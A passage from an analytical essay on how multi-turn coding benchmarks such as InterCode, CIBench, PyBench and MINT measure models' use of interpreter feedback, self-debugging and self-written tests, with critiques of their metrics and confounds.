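| ReAct | model | 58.7% | 20.5% | 5.30 / 4.40 | 6.9% / 20.4% |
| Plan & Solve | model | 49.1% | 28.0% | 4.29 / 6.65 | 16.2% / 53.3% |

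On SQL, GPT-3.5 scored 11.4 points higher with ReAct than with Try Again, even though under ReAct it saw no reward and had to decide when to submit. It could therefore solve many of these tasks without the grader's help. The comparison doesn't show whether that help was useful, because the prompts also differed in other ways.

The most important difference is probably the worked examples. In one of the ReAct examples, a query fails because the table `high_schoolers` does not exist. The model then runs `SHOW TABLES`, finds `highschooler`, lists its columns and can then write a correct query. Most InterCode SQL tasks require the same procedure. The Plan & Solve prompt contains three example plans, and the published one begins by checking which tables are available. The Try Again prompt has no examples, only a note that commands can be used to learn about the database. It also restricts the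 model to writing code, which rules out written reasoning between commands.

ReAct and Try Again therefore differ in their examples, written thoughts, shown reward and stopping rule. The grader's help should raise the Try Again score, while the examples and thoughts should raise the ReAct score, and the published results show only the net effect. Measuring the effect of the stopping rule alone would require running the same prompt twice and changing only who ends the episode.

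The low rate of failed SQL commands under ReAct suggests that the examples taught the model to look up names before writing its query. Scores by difficulty in *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (2024) support this reading. GPT-3.5 solved 80.2% of easy SQL questions with ReAct and 72.5% with Try Again. The scores were 65.5% and 44.3% on medium questions, 47.1% and 43.7% on hard ones, and 20.5% and 21.1% on the hardest. ReAct led by 21 points on medium questions but had no lead on the hardest, which require much more than finding the right tables.

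On the Bash tasks, both strategies that let the agent decide when to stop scored below Single Turn, so GPT-3.5 did worse when it could run several commands than when it could run only one. The gap was widest on the second of the four groups of tasks, where ReAct solved 5.7% and Single Turn solved 39.6%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Bash instructions reward planning because they often have several parts. This could explain why Plan & Solve did better than ReAct, but not why both did worse than a single command. The rule that only the latest output counts is a more likely cause. It penalises agents for running checks after a correct command, but only in the two strategies where the agent decides when to stop. This explanation fits the order of the scores, but it is still a guess. Counting the saved episodes in which an earlier output would have earned full marks would test it.

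The choice of strategy also affected which tasks the model solved. On SQL, the model solved 708 tasks with at least one of ReAct and Plan & Solve, and 407 of those with both. On Bash, it solved 76 tasks with at least one and only 21 with both. A single score per model does not show this variation, and a low score under one prompt is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

Another small experiment combined planning with feedback from the grader. If the planned steps did not produce the right answer, the harness sent GPT-3.5 a message that there still seemed to be issues and gave it up to three more turns. The model solved 45.5% of 44 randomly chosen SQL tasks, compared with 49.1% of all the SQL tasks for plain Plan & Solve. A sample of 44 is too small to rule out an improvement of several points, but there was no sign of a large one.

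Comparing new agents with old scores can cause similar confusion. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a study of agents trained with help from a stronger model, compared its results on InterCode's Bash tasks with the top three entries on the InterCode leaderboard, all of which were Try Again scores. An agent that has to submit its own answer has a harder task than the agents behind those entries, so such a comparison may understate its progress. A comparison may instead overstate progress if the new agent has extra help. The GPT-4o-mini agent of Sarukkai and colleagues scored 75% with a single submission, slightly above the 73% for the prompt used with a visible reward and automatic ending, but it also had human-written example episodes to draw on.

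### Fewer successes in later turns

Most of the improvement in the Try Again episodes came early, and the success rates then levelled off. GPT-3.5's errors on SQL partly explain the early progress. The share of its commands that failed to run fell from 90.2% on the first turn to 46.4% on the second. On the second turn, 60.3% of commands contained `SHOW TABLES` or `DESC`, which lists a table's columns. The failure rate was lowest on the fifth turn, at 31.1%, then rose to between 42.9% and 51.5% from the sixth turn to the tenth.

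Yang and colleagues read the records of late turns and found models repeating earlier commands, ignoring recent output or persisting with an approach that wasn't working. Often a model made a small change to its last query and either kept the old mistake or introduced a new one. One task was to list each continent's id, name and number of countries. GPT-3.5 guessed a table called `continent`, received an error, listed the tables and looked up the columns of `continents`. It then queried only the `countries` table, although the gold query joins it with `continents`, and used up its remaining turns without solving the task.

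The researchers take the levelling-off as a sign that models get worse at picking out relevant information as the record of earlier turns grows. That may be true, but ending each episode when the model solves the task would produce a similar pattern by itself, because the later turns contain a growing proportion of tasks the model finds difficult. Success would slow down and errors could rise even if the model used feedback just as well on its tenth turn as on its second. Separating the two explanations requires following a fixed set of tasks from turn to turn, as some later studies of repeated repair have done.

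### A comparison with human programmers

Yang and colleagues also attempted 15 randomly chosen SQL tasks themselves. They had the same ten-turn limit and chose when to submit. They solved 13 of the tasks (87%). Most of their errors were SQL syntax mistakes in complicated queries, and they seldom invented table or column names.

People also split questions into smaller queries more often than the models did. To find the average weight of the most commonly owned dog breed, a person might first query for the breed and then use the answer in a second query. The models usually tried to answer the whole question with one query, even after they had looked up the tables and corrected several errors.

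A sample of 15 tasks is too small to measure the gap between people and models. The participants solved 13 (87%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 96%, a range that includes GPT-4's 73.7%. They had also designed the benchmark, so they would have known better than most programmers which answers would pass the grader. On the other hand, they had to recognise when they had finished, and GPT-4 did not have to. There is no score for GPT-4 deciding for itself when to stop, so the closest match in the published results is GPT-3.5 with ReAct, which also submitted its own answers and solved 58.7% of the tasks.

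## How benchmarks test a model with a code interpreter

A *code interpreter* is a tool that runs code a model writes and returns the result. Chat products offer one so that people can work through an analysis in stages, such as cleaning a table, charting it and then fitting a statistical model. Benchmarks for this kind of work often give the model a series of questions in one session, and variables it creates for one question remain available for the next. By contrast, each InterCode task has one instruction and one final answer. A series of questions is closer to real data analysis, but a wrong answer to the eighth question may come from a mistake on the second.

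### Sessions that keep their variables

Many of these benchmarks run code in a Jupyter notebook or in IPython, the Python program behind it. A notebook is a list of cells, each containing a few lines of code. A process called the kernel runs the cells and holds their variables in memory. As *Plainbook* (2026) explains, each cell runs in the kernel's current state, and the next cell runs in the resulting state.

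*CIBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example task about penguins. The model has to load a table of measurements, drop every row with missing data, and later mark the mean flipper length on a chart. If the model fills the gaps with zeros instead, no error appears, but the mean is too low even if the code that calculates it is correct.

A crash can also leave variables half updated. In an example from *CRANE-LLM* (2026), a cell trains a neural network and then crashes while checking it on other data. An agent that corrects the last lines and reruns the whole cell will train the network a second time, unless it first recreates the original. Fixing a notebook can therefore require repairing variables as well as code. According to *JunoBench* (2025), a collection of crashes from machine-learning notebooks, such crashes often depend on several cells and on what the kernel has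 stored.

Keeping variables also has advantages. The interpreter in *I-PTC* (2026) keeps the results of everything that ran before an error, so the agent can continue from there. The paper also argues that leftover variables cause agents less trouble than they cause people, since an agent's record lists every cell, output and error in the order they ran. The agent still has to work out from that record which version of a table is current. A persistent session can also shorten the context. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), the context was on average 3.9 times as long without one, because the agent had to repeat imports, data loading and explanations.

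### Who wrote the CIBench questions

CIBench has 234 tasks with about 1,900 questions in total. The tasks cover ten Python libraries: Pandas for tables; Matplotlib and Seaborn for charts; Scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow and LightGBM for machine learning; NLTK for text; OpenCV for images; and SciPy for mathematics and statistics.

GPT-4 wrote about half of the questions. Zhang and colleagues first asked it for 50 topics per library, then for notebooks of 10 to 15 steps on those topics, "from the easiest to the hardest". Each step had to require code and produce a number, structured text or a chart. Further prompts shortened the wording and added exact settings, so that any reasonable person's code would give the same result.

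GPT-4 often relied on famous datasets, such as the Titanic passenger list, and its questions and answers were not always accurate. The researchers, acting as the human experts, therefore wrote template tasks, drawing on GPT-4's tasks and on tutorials. The penguin task is one of these templates, and another dataset and column can replace the penguins and flipper lengths. Some of the template data came from GPT-4, and some had appeared within the past year, so models were less likely to have seen it in training. The researchers also checked the questions by hand. Each step had to produce unambiguous output and, ideally, run within a minute.

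CIBench has 1,430 distinct questions, of which 470 come from the templates and 960 were written by GPT-4. It also includes Chinese translations of the 470 template questions. A version of GPT-4 came first, but it may have had an advantage because much of the reference code came from a closely related model.

### End-to-end mode and oracle mode

In CIBench, the model works in the ReAct format and has up to three attempts at each question. Between attempts it receives the interpreter's output but no reward, unlike in InterCode's Try Again, so it has to detect a wrong number on its own.

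The benchmark tests every model in two modes. In *end-to-end mode*, the model continues from its own earlier code and results, including any mistakes. In *oracle mode*, the harness adds the correct code to the context after a failure, as an example for the model to use when it goes on to the next question. Zhang and colleagues present oracle mode as a simulation of human help.

Oracle mode measures learning from examples more than debugging. Once the correct code is in the context, the model no longer has to find or fix its own error, and the code can affect only its answers to later questions. Zhang and colleagues liken the mode to few-shot testing, in which a model sees solved examples before its own task. A person helping with an analysis would also be more likely to point out a mistake than to paste in a finished solution.

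In oracle mode, the correct code probably also repairs the session. Running that code seems necessary for later questions to find its variables. If the harness does run it, the next question starts from the right table whatever the model did before. A higher score in oracle mode can therefore come from seeing the correct code as an example or from having the correct variables, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

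The table gives scores for some of the models in percent, with end-to-end mode before the slash and oracle mode after it.

| Model | Code that runs | Numbers | Text | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 98.6 / 97.7 | 77.8 / 77.5 | 78.9 / 81.6 | 64.0 / 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2 / 94.8 | 74.1 / 81.7 | 79.0 / 79.7 | 61.1 / 71.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.1 / 82.8 | 64.9 / 72.9 | 55.7 / 74.2 | 63.6 / 62.0 |
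| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 83.0 / 88.6 | 45.4 / 67.5 | 55.9 / 73.5 | 53.0 / 67.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.6 / 84.5 | 55.6 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 83.7 | 54.6 / 61.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Chat | 77.7 / 70.4 | 52.6 / 48.1 | 64.6 / 44.3 | 51.8 / 42.9 |

Mixtral gained 22 points on numerical questions in oracle mode. GPT-4-1106-preview gained nothing on those questions but gained 9 points on charts, perhaps because the correct code showed it how the reference charts were drawn. InternLM2-7B did worse in oracle mode on all four measures, so correct examples do not help every model. CIBench's overall score gives the two modes equal weight.

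### The five measures

CIBench reports five measures in each mode:

- *Tool-call rate* is the share of cases in which the model calls the interpreter as instructed. Most models score above 90%, but DeepSeek-67B-Chat managed only 76.9% in end-to-end mode.
- *Executable rate* is the share of code that runs without an error.
- *Numeric accuracy* is the accuracy of the numerical results.
- *Text score* compares printed text with the reference using ROUGE, a measure of overlapping wording that researchers developed for summaries.
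- *Visualization score* compares the model's chart with the reference chart using structural similarity, a measure from image processing.

ROUGE has the same weakness as BLEU, since a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. Suppose the reference output gives the number of penguins of each species as "Adelie 146 Chinstrap 68 Gentoo 119". If the model's code doesn't drop the incomplete rows, it prints "Adelie 152 Chinstrap 68 Gentoo 124". Four of the six words match, so the simplest form of ROUGE gives 0.67, although two of the three counts are wrong.

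Structural similarity compares two images window by window. For a small window x in one image and the matching window y in the other, it is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

where μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is the variance of its brightness, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Two blank white windows also score 1, so charts on a white background get credit for their empty space. A correct chart with a different size or axis range can lose points.

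Zhang and colleagues defend the measure by showing that, on part of the benchmark, its scores correlate strongly with those from GPT-4V, a model that can read images. But they told GPT-4V to reward attractive colours and shapes as well as charts that matched the question. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that either method would catch an attractive chart that plots the wrong data.

CIBench's overall score is the unweighted average of its numeric, text and visualization scores, even though it has 788 visualization questions and only 116 text questions. One text question therefore counts more than six times as much as one visualization question. A further 492 questions, about a quarter of the total, have no output check, so any code that runs passes them.

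### Code that runs and is still wrong

In end-to-end mode, 98.6% of GPT-4-1106-preview's code ran without an error, but its numeric accuracy was only 77.8%. The first figure covers 1,900 questions and the second covers only the 504 numerical ones, so the gap between them is not exactly the share of questions on which working code gave a wrong answer. If the executable rate counts each question once, GPT-4's code crashed on about 27 questions. Even if all 27 were numerical, they would explain only about 5 of the 22 percentage points it lost on numeric accuracy. As a rough minimum, then, its code ran but produced the wrong number on about 17% of the numerical questions.

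The executable rate is not a reliable way to rank models. Mixtral's code ran more often than Llama-3-8B's (83.0% against 78.6%), but its numerical results were correct less often (45.4% against 55.6%).

In one published error that looks harmless, GPT-4 had to train a network for three epochs (passes through the data) and display the loss for the last epoch, a measure of the network's error. Its program displayed the losses for all three. The interpreter's response didn't indicate a problem, so GPT-4 would have had to compare the output with the question to know that it should use its remaining attempts.

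### What a second attempt adds

To test debugging, Zhang and colleagues varied the maximum number of attempts. Every measure improved with more attempts. For most models, the second attempt brought the largest gain, especially in executable rate, numeric accuracy and chart scores. The researchers conclude that models can correct their own bugs "to a certain extent".

The experiment does not control for the effect of simply trying again. One possible control is fresh sampling, in which the model writes a new solution without seeing its failed one. This would have required a higher temperature, because the models ran at temperature zero, where they give nearly the same output each time for the same prompt. Another option would be to keep the failed code in the context but replace the interpreter's output with only a request to try again. Without either control, it is unclear how much of the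 gain came from the error messages.

Some of the gain may have come from looking up column names rather than from debugging, as with GPT-3.5 on InterCode's SQL tasks. The end-to-end mode also magnifies the effect of a repair. If a model fixes its code for loading the data and this also makes its next five answers correct, that one repair adds six successes to the score.

### Which errors a message reveals

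Zhang and colleagues manually sorted errors made by GPT-4-1106-preview into four types. They classed 40.4% as reasoning errors, meaning faulty logic on a complex problem, and 31.9% as failures to follow the instructions. Another 23.4% were basic coding errors, and 4.3% were hallucinations, such as nonexistent parameters. These percentages match 19, 15, 11 and 2 errors out of 47, so the sample may have been small.

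Hallucinations and basic coding errors usually stop the program, and the error message often includes the offending word. In one case, GPT-4 passed LightGBM a parameter that the function does not accept, and the error message included the parameter's name. Reasoning errors and missed instructions, which make up 72.3% of all errors, are more likely to produce no error message.

Even when a reasoning error causes a crash, the interpreter's message may not explain the mistake. GPT-4 once grouped a table by weight, which turned the weight column into row labels, and then tried to use "Weight" as a column. The interpreter reported only that "Weight" could not be found. To fix the code, GPT-4 would have had to work out that its previous line had moved the column.

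The categories also overlap. In three of the published examples, GPT-4 used a name that was not defined in the session. The researchers filed the undefined setting for an image function under instruction following, the undefined vocabulary list under hallucination, and the undefined but usual abbreviation for a charting library under code. The interpreter raised the same type of error for all three, so the published shares can't be used to work out what share of errors feedback could fix.

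### How far CIBench differs from one-shot tests

CIBench scores correlated above 0.7 with scores on each of six other benchmarks, including HumanEval, MBPP and the school maths problems of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues infer that better reasoning and coding would raise CIBench scores. That is plausible, but the models they tested ranged from small open ones to GPT-4, and stronger models tend to do better on almost any test. A high correlation was therefore likely whether or not CIBench's session and repeated attempts tested anything new. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variation in scores unexplained (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

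Most models did worse on longer stretches of a task. Llama-3-70B scored 67.1 on stretches of two to four steps and 42.0 on those of more than four. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps would produce such a decline, but so would rising difficulty, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each notebook harder as it went on.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures work poorly for questions that involve randomness or training a model. A neural network usually starts from random values, so two correct programs can end with different losses, and comparing both with one reference number would mark at least one of them wrong. Checking only that the code runs avoids this problem, but it also passes a program that trains the network badly.

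### PyBench and MINT

*PyBench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to ten steps for each of 143 tasks involving files, such as analysing a spreadsheet or editing a photograph. Gemma-2-27B passed 69.2% of the tasks and CodeLlama-34B passed 6.3%, although their one-shot scores on HumanEval were similar, at 49.4% and 51.8%.

Part of that may be the ability to use the harness. The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model, one that put its code between plain markers and one that called the interpreter as a function. The version with markers passed 58.7% of the tasks, while the function-calling version passed 19.6% because it often got the format wrong or forgot to call the tool.

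PyBench's scores should be read with some caution. Its unit tests are sometimes very lenient, and a website task can pass if the output folder contains any HTML file. The researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge and checked 60 runs by hand. The judge and the unit tests agreed on 43 of them. On the other 17, the judge was right 12 times and the unit tests 5 times. Some of the published totals also don't match the category scores. Llama-3-70B's category scores imply about 50% overall, but the results list 78.3%.

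*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 586 tasks from eight existing datasets, including 136 coding tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. The model has up to five turns. In each turn it can run Python code or propose an answer, with at most two answers in total. A correct answer ends the episode, and after a wrong answer the harness returns "Your answer is wrong". Each additional turn raised success rates by about 1 to 8 percentage points.

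Wang and colleagues' choice of tasks distorts GPT-3.5's gain. They removed tasks that GPT-3.5 had finished within two turns to keep those that needed interaction. GPT-3.5 then solved 2.7% of the remaining tasks with one turn and 36.2% with five, the steepest improvement of any model, but its low starting point was largely a result of the selection. Claude 2, which was not used in the filtering, went from 26.4% to 39.9%.

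### Longer sessions in 2026

The models in these studies are now outdated, and newer benchmarks make the data harder to find or the sessions much longer. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) hid the relevant files among an average of 980 others, and the best agent answered 61.1% of 1,009 questions correctly. The paper calls this measure "execution accuracy", but it is the share of correct answers, not the share of code that runs. The score is low partly because the researchers had a model rewrite questions that other models solved too easily.

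*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a persistent Jupyter session with an average of 33 requests per task. Later requests often change an earlier definition or return to an old one. In an analysis of Netflix markets, for example, request 24 needs the list of markets from request 23 but the scores from request 12. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenths of a task.

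Problems specific to long sessions accounted for 52% to 69% of each model's failures among the errors that Xu and colleagues classified. The largest group of these were steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong earlier result. Forgetting was less common. *CaveAgent* (2026) also suggests that storing values is the easier part of a long session. It directly inspected the variables of a simulated smart home or bank account to test whether agents could keep them correct over 40 turns. Some models got the maximum score, and the rest scored between 81.3% and 98.7%.

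*StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors carry over by comparing the error rate among answers that depend on at least one wrong earlier answer with the rate among answers that don't. For GPT-5.5 on LongDS-Bench, the first rate was 55 percentage points higher. Carry-over doesn't account for the whole gap, since a difficult analysis produces wrong answers both early and late. But when a second model kept track of which results were still valid, the gap fell to 51 points and GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 47.14% to 54.12%.

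These scores are hard to compare across papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.97% on LongDS-Bench in tests by Xu and colleagues and 44.53% in tests by Liao and colleagues, who used a different harness. That difference is larger than the gaps between most of the leading models.

Xu and colleagues also cleared the kernel once during each task, leaving GPT-5.4 with the conversation but none of its variables, and compared its later answers with those from an uninterrupted run. Clearing the kernel helped slightly on tasks where the uninterrupted run had gone badly or moderately well, and made the answers much worse where it had gone well. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reset removes wrong variables in the bad sessions and useful ones in the good sessions. This is plausible, but chance would produce the same pattern, because unusually bad runs tend to go better when repeated and unusually good ones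 tend to go worse, even without a reset. A second uninterrupted run of each task would show how much of the pattern appears without a reset.

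## What the model is told between attempts

After a failed attempt, a harness may return only a verdict that the code is wrong, or it may include the input on which the code failed. Researchers can vary this feedback to estimate how much of the gain over several turns comes from its content and how much comes from knowing the answer was wrong and trying again. An accurate pass/fail verdict alone can account for most of the gain. Incorrect details can make a model perform worse than it would with no feedback.

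### Self-debugging step by step

In 2023 Chen, Lin and colleagues turned self-debugging into a fixed procedure. It requires no extra training, only prompts with worked examples of debugging:

1. *Generate.* The model writes a program from the task description.
2. *Execute.* The harness runs the program, on tests if there are any.
3. *Explain.* The model describes what its code does.
4. *Judge.* Test results decide whether the program is wrong. Where tests are missing or incomplete, the model has to decide.
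5. *Revise.* If the verdict is "wrong", the model gets a feedback message and writes a new version.
6. *Stop.* The loop ends when the verdict is "correct", or after ten turns. Most successful repairs took three turns or fewer.

The explaining step imitates "rubber duck debugging", in which a programmer explains code line by line to a rubber duck and often notices the mistake along the way.

Chen, Lin and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback:

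- A *bare verdict* is a single sentence, such as "The SQL prediction above is wrong. Please fix the SQL."
- *Unit-test results* show a failed test, the expected output, and the actual output or error message.
- A *code explanation* is the model's own description of its program.
- An *execution trace* is the model's line-by-line account of what happens when the program runs. The model imagines these steps, so the trace can be wrong.

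One of their examples shows what test results can add. A C++ function turns the character for a digit into a number by subtracting the character "0", which works because C++ treats characters as numbers. The model copied the subtraction into Python, where it causes an error. When told only that the code was wrong, the model did not fix it. When the feedback included the error message about subtracting one string from another, the model added Python's `ord` function, which converts a character to a number.

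Later studies added new kinds of feedback. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) includes real intermediate values from a debugger, and *FeedbackEval* (2025) includes comments in the style of an expert reviewer.

### Which tests the model can see

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested the procedure on three datasets, which differ in how many tests the model can see.

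Spider, a set of database questions, has no tests. The prompt lists each table's columns and one sample row, so the model doesn't have to look up names as it does in InterCode. The harness runs the model's query and returns up to two rows of the result. The model then explains the query, compares the explanation with the question and decides whether the query is right. When Codex judged its queries without explaining them, its accuracy stayed at 81.3%, because models could rarely tell right queries from wrong ones this way. With explanations, it reached 84.1%. The other three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarCoder) gained at most 1.1 points.

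On TransCoder, the model translates 560 C++ functions into Python. The prompt for each function includes all ten of its unit tests, and the same tests determine the final score. Only programs that fail a test enter the debugging loop, and the grader ends each episode, so the model never has to judge whether its own code is correct.

MBPP comes between the two, with one visible test and two hidden ones. If the program passes the visible test, the model still has to decide whether the program is correct.

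A pass on tests that the model has already seen is weaker evidence that the code is correct. The model can fit its program to those particular inputs, deliberately or not, and each new version is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Suppose a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If a model writes ten wrong versions with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the loop stops at the first that does. Real versions usually share faults, so the true figure would be lower, but it still rises with the number of attempts.

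In TransCoder, the original C++ function gives the right answer for any valid input. Researchers could therefore check the Python version simply by running both on new inputs after the loop ends and comparing the results.

### What a correct verdict is worth

The table shows two models' success rates in percent. In the second row, each model judged its own code without running it. In the rows below, the feedback came from tests.

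| Feedback | Codex, TransCoder | GPT-4, TransCoder | Codex, MBPP | GPT-4, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debugging | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Model's own bare verdict | 83.4 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 76.0 |
| Bare verdict from tests | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test results and imagined trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

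Codex's best result on TransCoder is 12.1 points above its starting score. About three quarters of that gain, 8.9 points, came from telling Codex only that its program had failed and letting it try again. Test results added 2.3 points and explanations 0.9.

GPT-4 gained slightly more in total, 13.1 points, but only 3.6 came from the bare verdict. Test results added 7.9 points and explanations 1.6, so the content of the feedback mattered more for GPT-4. This may be because the debugging prompts contain worked examples of repairs, which Chen, Lin and colleagues suspect GPT-4 follows less closely than Codex does. If so, GPT-4 would depend more on the feedback itself.

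The second row shows how much the scores depend on a correct verdict. Codex scored 83.4% when it judged its own translations, 5.9 points less than when the tests judged them. On MBPP, its own verdicts lowered its score by 3.8 points. When the models could not run the tests, explanations and imagined traces helped a little, but the best scores on TransCoder were still only 83.9% for Codex and 78.4% for GPT-4. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first answers.

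Even a bare right-or-wrong verdict has several effects. It keeps the model from revising correct programs, and it gives the model another attempt at each wrong one with the failed code and the worked examples in context. Separating these effects requires further controls, such as replacing the verdict with a meaningless message or asking for a fresh solution.

### Predicting the output instead of running the code

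An imagined execution trace sometimes lowered scores. Adding one to the test results reduced Codex's TransCoder score from 91.6% to 87.9%, below its score when it was told only whether its code was correct.

Training can make models better at predicting a program's output without running it. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on written explanations of real program runs and rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. In their debugging loop, the model writes a program and predicts its output on each public test without seeing the expected output. It then sees the predicted and expected outputs together and either submits or revises the program. The submitted program is scored on private tests.

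A version of CWM, a coding model from Meta, was trained to predict outputs and revise its programs. It solved 57.8% of 282 contest problems with its first programs and 63.2% with its final ones. With real outputs instead of predicted ones, it reached 65.3%. A version trained only to solve problems scored 60.8% in one attempt, so the benefit of learning to predict outputs and revise was 2.4 points.

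The same loop lowered the scores of models without the special training. The original CWM fell from 49.0% to 44.2%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 44.7% to 34.1%. Maimon and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that the models struggled to predict outputs and ignored the feedback.

### Tests the model writes for itself

A model can write its own tests, as programmers usually have to. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, asked four models to write ten tests for each problem from its description alone. The harness ran the model's program on these tests, and the model could revise the program up to twice. The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, which draws on programming contests. All four models ran at temperature zero.

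They compared two types of feedback. *Post-execution* feedback comes from comparing the program's output with the test's expected output. The model received either a bare verdict or the details of the failed test. For *in-execution* feedback, the harness divides the program into short blocks, runs it on one of the model's test inputs and records the variables before and after each block. Unlike the traces of Chen, Lin and colleagues, these records contain real values. The model gets no verdict or expected output, so it has to work out from the values whether the program meets the task's requirements.

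The table shows the percentage of problems solved after two rounds on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The middle two columns show results with detailed post-execution feedback.

| Model | One-shot | Benchmark's tests | Own tests | Own inputs, real trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
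| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

All four models improved with feedback from the benchmark's tests and got worse with feedback from tests they wrote themselves. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the feedback probably came from the same enlarged test sets used for scoring. Claude's score on MBPP's original tests fell by 0.8 points after one round. Only programs that failed the feedback tests were revised, so the score could fall only if the feedback included tests beyond the original ones.

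The models' tests were faulty mainly because their expected outputs were wrong. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct. A single wrong expected output among ten is enough to fail a correct program, and all the expected outputs were correct for only 59% of the problems.

A rough calculation shows why faulty tests do so much harm on easy problems. GPT-4o's first program was right for about 151 of the 164 HumanEval problems. If the faulty test sets were spread evenly, about 62 of the right programs (41%) would fail at least one test. Even if the tests caught all of the roughly 13 wrong programs, false alarms would outnumber real faults by almost five to one. The actual ratio was probably lower, since hard problems are likely to lead to both wrong programs and wrong tests. But Chen, Tao and colleagues still found more false alarms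 than real faults on HumanEval and MBPP.

In one example, GPT-4o had to write a function that returns the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. Its first program was correct, but one of its tests expected 1 where the right answer was 4. When given the failed test, GPT-4o reinterpreted the task and broke the program. When given only the real trace, it judged the program correct and left it unchanged.

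When the tests were unreliable, bare verdicts did less harm than detailed feedback. Claude's score on HumanEval+ fell to 86.6% with bare verdicts and to 79.3% with details. A false expected output gives the model a wrong target instead of only prompting it to look again, as a false verdict does. In the experiments of Chen, Lin and colleagues, where the tests were correct, detailed feedback usually did better than bare verdicts. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, its expected outputs were all correct for only 48% of the HumanEval problems, and its score with detailed feedback fell slightly further.

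On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved only 46.0% of the 450 problems at first, so a failed test was more likely to indicate a real fault. Its score rose to 49.1% with bare verdicts and 48.0% with details. The other three models' scores still fell with details, including Claude's, which dropped from 55.8% to 49.3%.

Real traces were safer, but the gains were small. GPT-4o improved by 0.6 points on HumanEval+, which amounts to one problem. On LiveCodeBench, the four models gained between 0.5 and 1.6 points after two rounds. Much of the advantage over post-execution feedback may be because the models had less reason to change correct programs.

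Improving the expected outputs in tests can make repairs much more successful. *Nexus* (2025) gave GPT-4.1-Mini one chance to repair faulty HumanEval programs after showing it a failed test. When a model had written the expected outputs directly, 28.41% of the repaired programs passed the hidden tests. The figure was 69.32% when the outputs came from the Nexus system, in which several model agents work them out with the help of code execution.

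Self-written tests were still a problem for models in early 2026. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 faulty solutions to contest problems and told them that each contained a bug. The models repaired 58.6% on average without a test, but only 51.8% when they first wrote their own test. With a test supplied from an earlier stage, which could also be wrong, they repaired 55.9%. In a separate task, 86% of the models' test inputs were valid, but only 61% of their tests had a correct expected output and exposed the fault.

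Bansal and colleagues also looked at the cases where both the supplied test and the model's own test were good. The models repaired 64.2% of these with their own test and 63.9% without any test, so a good self-written test made almost no difference. However, the models had already been told that the code was wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a test helps by detecting errors, which is one of its main uses.

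A model's own tests can also pass a wrong program, which ends the loop too early. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied programs that needed repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Such updates can change a result without causing an error. Python's `sum`, for example, became more accurate, so its totals may no longer match those in old accounts. In one experiment, models wrote whole repaired programs. Among the wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b that ran without an error, 51.7% passed a check on typical inputs. When the researchers added one unusual input based on the update's release notes, 11.4% passed. That input also caught eight of the nine wrong programs that had passed the model's own tests.

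Chen, Zhu and colleagues exchanged tests between models and found little sign that a model's programs and tests share the same misreadings of the task. Tests from the same model were no worse at catching wrong repairs than tests from other models, and the strongest model's tests worked best. These findings are tentative because the comparison covered only 21 tasks.

### Feedback from a simulated user

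Chat users often leave out details and then correct the result. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) imitated this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet shorten programming questions to one sentence. The tested model sees only the short version. Another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has the full question and a correct solution, plays the user and comments on each attempt. The tested model gets up to five attempts, stopping early if one is correct.

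One question asks how long an airline passenger in a given seat will wait for lunch. The short version omits the order in which the flight attendants serve the seats. The simulated user can then point out that the program uses the wrong order. This comment is useful, but it supplies information missing from the short version, to which the program could have been a sensible answer.

Pan and colleagues tested ten models. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed, which is more lenient than the percentage of problems solved.

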